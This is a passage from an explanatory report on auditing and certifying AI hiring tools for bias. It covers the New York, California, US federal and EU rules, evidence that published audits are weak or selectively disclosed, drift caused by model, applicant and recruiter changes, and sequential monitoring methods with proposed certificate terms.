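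*Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies can feasibly or legitimately decide such questions where fundamental rights are at stake. The drafting has also been slow, which helped cause the postponement. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency shortcut by the two European bodies responsible. If the consultation on a draft goes well, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. A vendor that advertises conformity with prEN 18283 now is relying on a draft that may still change.

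#### California

California applies its existing discrimination law to automated hiring. Employers are still liable for discrimination when software made or influenced the decision, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The regulations do not require a bias test, but in a discrimination case the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, its results, and how the employer responded. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

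This is probably the most sensible of the approaches for anyone with a tool like the vendor's. A careless test does little to help an employer, and a good test could count against an employer that ignored it. In July 2026, state lawmakers were also working on bills that would explicitly require testing and disclosure.

#### The US federal government

Federal law still forbids employment practices that have an unjustified disparate impact, but the responsible agencies are pulling back from enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority, and the Justice Department's opinion and the EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines followed in 2026. No federal rule requires an employer to measure its hiring tool's selection rates. Private plaintiffs can still sue, so employers still benefit from having a record that they searched for alternatives.

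The federal government's "unbiased AI" purchasing principles concern political bias, although they sound more like a demand for the absence of bias than any other rule here. A federal contract is therefore not evidence that a hiring tool is fair.

### How New York's law has worked

New York's law is the best test so far of whether mandatory audits have any effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

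The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might have no such tool, might have sent the notice by email, or might have concluded that the law doesn't apply, since each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for New York jobs but kept them elsewhere.

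Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But employers choose whether to publish. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold bad results, since the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could be evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit.

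In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if just one is low. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small categories.

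The quality of the evidence was a bigger problem:

- At least one audit used random numbers in place of applicants' scores. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.
- In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the tool was for.
- In 83%, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several audits the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the others.

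Missing data can change an audit's result, as it could for the screening tool when 100 applicants did not state their group. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated published impact ratios for the worst case, in which every applicant of unknown group belonged to the group in question and was rejected by the tool. In that case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% could still be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, as they acknowledge, but an audit that can't rule it out is weak support for a certificate.

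Even so, some companies presented these audits as certificates. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints,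 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. Their figures, however, agree with DLA Piper's.

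Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. A stricter department could catch employers that publish nothing, but it still couldn't penalise an employer under Local Law 144 for a bad ratio unless the city changed the law.

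### Whether documentation is worth having

Critics say that paperwork replaces results, and New York's experience gives them a good deal of support. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring or increased it. Employers could comply without changing any decisions, and some gained a document they could show customers as proof of fairness. The EU's approach carries a similar risk, since a company can examine its data carefully, document everything and still release a tool with a large disparity.

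However, the critics could make their case only because some employers published their audits. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the audit based on random numbers because its authors had disclosed where the numbers came from. They could calculate the effect of missing data because many audits stated how many applicants were missing. Nobody can check the one-line statement "This model is free of bias" in this way. With a record, readers can also tell whether a vendor searched for alternatives and found none or never looked, which no test of the finished tool can reveal.

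A certificate requires documentation, but documentation can't replace a test result. Many employers will stay silent about a disparity if an honest record of it exposes them to a lawsuit and silence carries little risk. California's rule handles this problem better than New York's because it lets courts count a lack of testing against an employer. Lawmakers could also give some legal protection to companies that publish a disparity and promptly reduce it, but they would have to keep companies from using that protection to delay.

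A buyer can demand documentation before any law requires it. The employer in the running example can refuse to pay for version 3.2 until the vendor supplies the number of applicants and selections for each job and group, the number whose group is unknown, the date both sides agreed on the tolerance, and the results of the fixes that failed. It can also insist on the right to have someone else repeat the test.

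## Keeping the finding valid after release

Suppose the vendor fixes the tool, collects enough applications and passes the equivalence test. The employer can then sign a certificate, but the test describes the system only as it was at the time. Drift, a change after testing in the model, its inputs or its use, can make a true finding false. Four kinds of change matter:

- The model. The vendor may retrain it, or the company that supplies the language model behind the tool may replace it.
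- The people. Next year's applicants may differ from those in the test.
- The threshold or instructions. Suppose 60 of the 150 people selected from group A scored above 85, but only 30 of the 140 from group B did. Raising the pass mark from 70 to 85 would lower the impact ratio from 0.93 to 0.50.
- The recruiters. Suppose they interviewed everyone on the tool's list during the test. If they later interview 135 of the 150 from group A and 105 of the 140 from group B, the interview rates are 27% and 21%, and the impact ratio is 0.78.

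Changing a language model's instructions can affect bias as much as changing the model. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, details about the employer were enough to bring out bias, so an employer that adds a paragraph about its culture needs a new test. Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' internal calculations to neutralise signals of race and gender, which kept the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 points in every scenario they tested. This fix may remain effective across changes in wording better than an instruction not to discriminate, but it requires access to the model's internals.

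Bias can also move from one human decision to another. After ride-sharing platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, Mejia and Parker (2021) no longer found discrimination in which requests drivers accepted, but did find it in which accepted rides they cancelled. Facchini (2026) cites this case in *Auditing a Moving Target*. The case concerns drivers, but an auditor who checks only the list a hiring tool gives recruiters could miss the same kind of shift in the recruiters' decisions.

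### When the applicants change

Suppose the screening tool selects 60% of applicants who have worked in customer service and 10% of those who haven't, whatever their group. After the test, the employer runs a recruitment drive that brings in 400 more applicants from group B, none of whom have worked in customer service.

| | Group A, both years | Group B, first year | Group B, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
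| Applicants with experience | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Applicants without | 300 | 320 | 720 |
| Selected, with experience | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| Selected, without | 30 | 32 | 72 |
| Selection rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Impact ratio | | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The model, pass mark and recruiters are the same, and 40 more people from group B pass. But the tool now fails the four-fifths rule, and the 90% interval for the gap, about 6 to 14 points, is entirely outside the vendor's five-point tolerance. The federal guidelines might excuse the ratio because of the recruitment drive, but the certificate would still be false because it covers everyone who applies. A claim about applicants with equal experience would have remained true, but the vendor would have had to justify controlling for experience.

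Real populations change too. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied three models that predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital or get pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on about 1.57 million operations. The models stayed the same, but the accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients.

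An auditor who looked only at calibration would have thought the pneumonia model was becoming fairer. Its calibration got worse mainly for men, which narrowed the gap between men and women.

Davis and colleagues also tested versions of the models that they recalibrated whenever calibration got worse for patients as a whole. This returned the accuracy gap between the sexes almost to its original size in the readmission model and limited its growth in the mortality model, but made no difference in the pneumonia model. They describe the study as exploratory, and women had only 9% of the operations. Still, a vendor that updates a model to improve its overall performance can't assume the update benefits every group.

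### Audits of models that someone else controls

An employer that uses a commercial language model doesn't decide when the model changes. Facchini studied how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. Facchini had each model play a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a start-up and decide whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest less prestigious universities in the same countries. The names indicated two genders and six origins.

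Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and five weeks after that, making 248,400 calls in total to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and a hosting platform had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the access route that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name.

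The table shows how much more the models invested on average in founders from elite universities. The effect size is that difference divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

| Provider | Original model, September 2025 | Same model, September 2026 | Successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €16,950 (effect size 0.47) | €12,966 (0.37) | €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (0.42) | Retired | €21,051 (0.41) |
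| DeepSeek | €31,421 (0.24) | Withdrawn from the access route | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (0.23) | Retired | €19,691 (0.51) |

GPT-4.1 received identical prompts in both years, but its preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and a preference for French names over White American ones disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant in the strictest test, which treated the 36 founder names as the sample and corrected for multiple comparisons. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite effect was 0.38, almost the same as in September, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the change over the year.

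The advantage for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch. When six models judged six different pitches, it was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. But its form could change between versions of a model. DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have thought the bias was shrinking.

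Facchini also examined the providers' documentation and contracts. No provider promised in its contract to keep a model stable or to give notice of changes to a particular model. OpenAI and Mistral say they give six months' notice for their main models, but each gave three months for a model in the study. When Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026, it disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses. A provider can also change the system around a model. In July 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same parameters but a new safety filter.

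This is one author's study of one task, and the exact figures may not apply to hiring. Education is not a protected trait, and Facchini does not claim that the advantage is unfair. Three of the four successors were tested a year after the originals, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a new model from the effect of other changes during that year. The 2025 data lack a record of which model answered, and Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds. The test of each 2026 model was repeated only once, which makes it hard to interpret a jump in the effect for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. But no statistical test is needed to establish that access to three of the four original models has been lost.

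Facchini concludes that a class of models shares the bias, while the evidence covers one model on one date, and suggests auditing whole classes. Such audits would help buyers know what to look for, but they would not support a certificate with a five-point tolerance, because the size of the effect changed.

### Updates that preserve the audited gap

An owner could avoid some retesting if an auditor could determine in advance which updates are harmless. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study this for the gap in selection rates. The owner tells the auditor which family of models it may switch to, such as neural networks of a certain design. The auditor estimates the current model's gap from a sample of its decisions and looks for models in that family with the same gap, within a margin ε. Ajarra and Basu call these the "prospect class".

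An allowed update can change many individual decisions. If a new model selects an entirely different 150 people from group A and 140 from group B, the gap is still two points. Yan and Zhang's earlier method was stricter because it required the new model to give the same answers for the people the auditor had already asked about. Ajarra and Basu object that this leaves almost no room for real updates. But their looser rule permits a new model that rejects far more suitable people from group B, as long as it selects enough unsuitable ones to keep the rate the same.

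Whether the auditor can learn this from a sample depends on how flexible the family is. Ajarra and Basu measure flexibility by the number of different patterns of group treatment the family can produce. If their measure, the "SP dimension", is finite, a large enough sample lets the auditor find a model whose gap is as close as the family allows, but no sample size guarantees this if it is infinite. Finding every harmless update is harder. Ajarra and Basu prove it is possible for a finite list of models, and for larger families they estimate the share of models that preserve the gap.

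To find one suitable model on a list of N candidates, the sample size that they prove sufficient grows in proportion to

(18 / ε²) × ln(8N / δ)

where δ is the accepted risk of error. Taken at face value, this gives about 86,000 people for 1,000 candidates, a five-point margin and a 5% risk. The vendor would do better to choose its new version first and then test that version alone, which takes a few thousand applications if the true gap is small. It can reuse old applications for this if it did not use them to train or choose the new version, and if they still resemble the current ones.

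Ajarra and Basu ran small experiments and left language models to future work. Their guarantees also assume that the population stays the same, so they would not protect the employer from the effect of its recruitment drive.

### Monitoring by betting

A monitor checks decisions as they arrive. Repeating an ordinary significance test every month is a poor way to do this because, as Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working*, the test will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of monitoring for language-model evaluations, a common rolling test raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams without drift on one dataset and 67% on another.

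Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a method that allows continuous checking. In a simplified version, the auditor bets imaginary money that the tool favours group A:

1. Start with $1.
2. Take the next applicant from each group and choose a stake, such as 0.2, before seeing the decisions.
3. If the tool selects only the applicant from group A, multiply the money by 1.2. If it selects only the one from group B, multiply by 0.8. If the decisions are the same, leave the money unchanged.
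4. Raise an alarm if the money reaches $20. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

These are typical results for 100 pairs:

| Decisions | Money multiplied by | Tool selects 30% of both groups | Tool selects 40% of A and 20% of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A selected | 1.2 | 21 pairs | 32 pairs |
| Only B selected | 0.8 | 21 pairs | 12 pairs |
| Same decision | 1 | 58 pairs | 56 pairs |
| Money after 100 pairs | | $0.42 | $23 |

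The auditor can check the results after every pair and stop at any time without increasing the false alarm rate. If the tool has no gap, the bets are fair, so the average amount held across many auditors stays at $1. If more than one in 20 of them reached $20, raised an alarm and stopped, the average would be above $1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

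To allow for the vendor's five-point tolerance, the auditor subtracts 0.05 from the difference between the two decisions before applying the stake. The auditor also runs a second game to detect gaps in favour of group B, and raises the alarm threshold to $40 in each game because two games give two chances of a false alarm. With the same stake, the tool in the last column would typically set off the alarm after about 170 pairs.

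A fixed stake works badly if drift starts late, because the auditor would typically have almost no money left after 1,000 pairs with no gap. Chugg and colleagues instead adjust the stake after each pair, based on the earlier results. They prove that the expected delay in detecting a lasting gap then has the same bound, up to a constant factor, as if monitoring had begun when the gap opened.

### Why silence is not a pass

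The monitor is designed on the assumption that the tool complies, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of compliance, like a nonsignificant test result. Small violations take a long time to detect. Even with an ideal stake, the monitor would need roughly 1,100 pairs to detect the ten-point gap after the recruitment drive, and roughly 29,000 to detect a six-point gap. An employer with 1,000 applicants a year from each group might wait 29 years to detect the six-point gap.

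*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested a sequential audit that can accept a model, reject it or end without a verdict. The audit was meant to reject models with gaps above five percentage points. Two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points between men and women in the share of truly positive cases they identified, but the audit reached no verdict in 80% and 70% of runs, respectively. It caught gaps of about 17 points in selection rates every time, after checking an average of about 200 people.

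A temporary gap can also close before enough data accumulates to detect it, and Chugg and colleagues do not guarantee that their monitor will catch it. A monitor of overall selection rates can't detect unequal error rates, or opposite disparities in phone and messaging jobs that offset each other. It also requires data on each applicant's group, which many applicants don't state.

### Terms for a certificate

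A certificate therefore needs conditions that end it early, as well as an expiry date. New York City requires a new audit every year, but the pattern of effects in GPT-4.1 changed within a year, and a single recruitment drive can change the applicants much sooner. For the screening tool, the vendor and employer might agree on these terms:

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version record | The tool's version, the dated name of any language model behind it, the full instructions, the pass mark and the numerical settings. The vendor logs which model answered for each application |
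| Expiry | 12 months after the test, or when the provider retires the model, if that is sooner |
| Changes that suspend the certificate until a new test | A new or redirected model, new instructions, a new pass mark, new input data or a new role for recruiters |
| Changes that require a new test within 30 days | The share of applicants with customer-service experience moves by more than five points in either group, or recruiters start rejecting more of the tool's selections from one group |
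| Monitoring | A betting monitor of final interview decisions, with a five-point tolerance. An alarm suspends the certificate |
| Renewal | A new equivalence test on recent applicants. The absence of alarms does not count as a pass |

The trigger based on experience would have detected the recruitment drive, since the share of experienced applicants in group B fell from 36% to 20%. The employer could have seen this drop in the application forms before the tool made any decisions. Scheduled tests are still necessary because nobody can list every relevant change in advance. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) likewise combines regular retesting on recent data with monitoring for declines in fairness.

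The term about new models is the hardest to enforce, because the vendor may not know that its supplier has changed the model. Facchini recommends using a fixed model version where one is available, recording which model answered each request, and treating a retirement notice or redirect as a reason for a new audit. The vendor can also rerun a saved set of matched prompts every week and investigate if the decisions change more than they normally do between runs. This could reveal a change the supplier did not announce, though it might miss one that affects only kinds of applications not represented in the saved prompts.

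A vendor that runs an openly available model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It would still have to watch for changes in the applicants and the recruiters.
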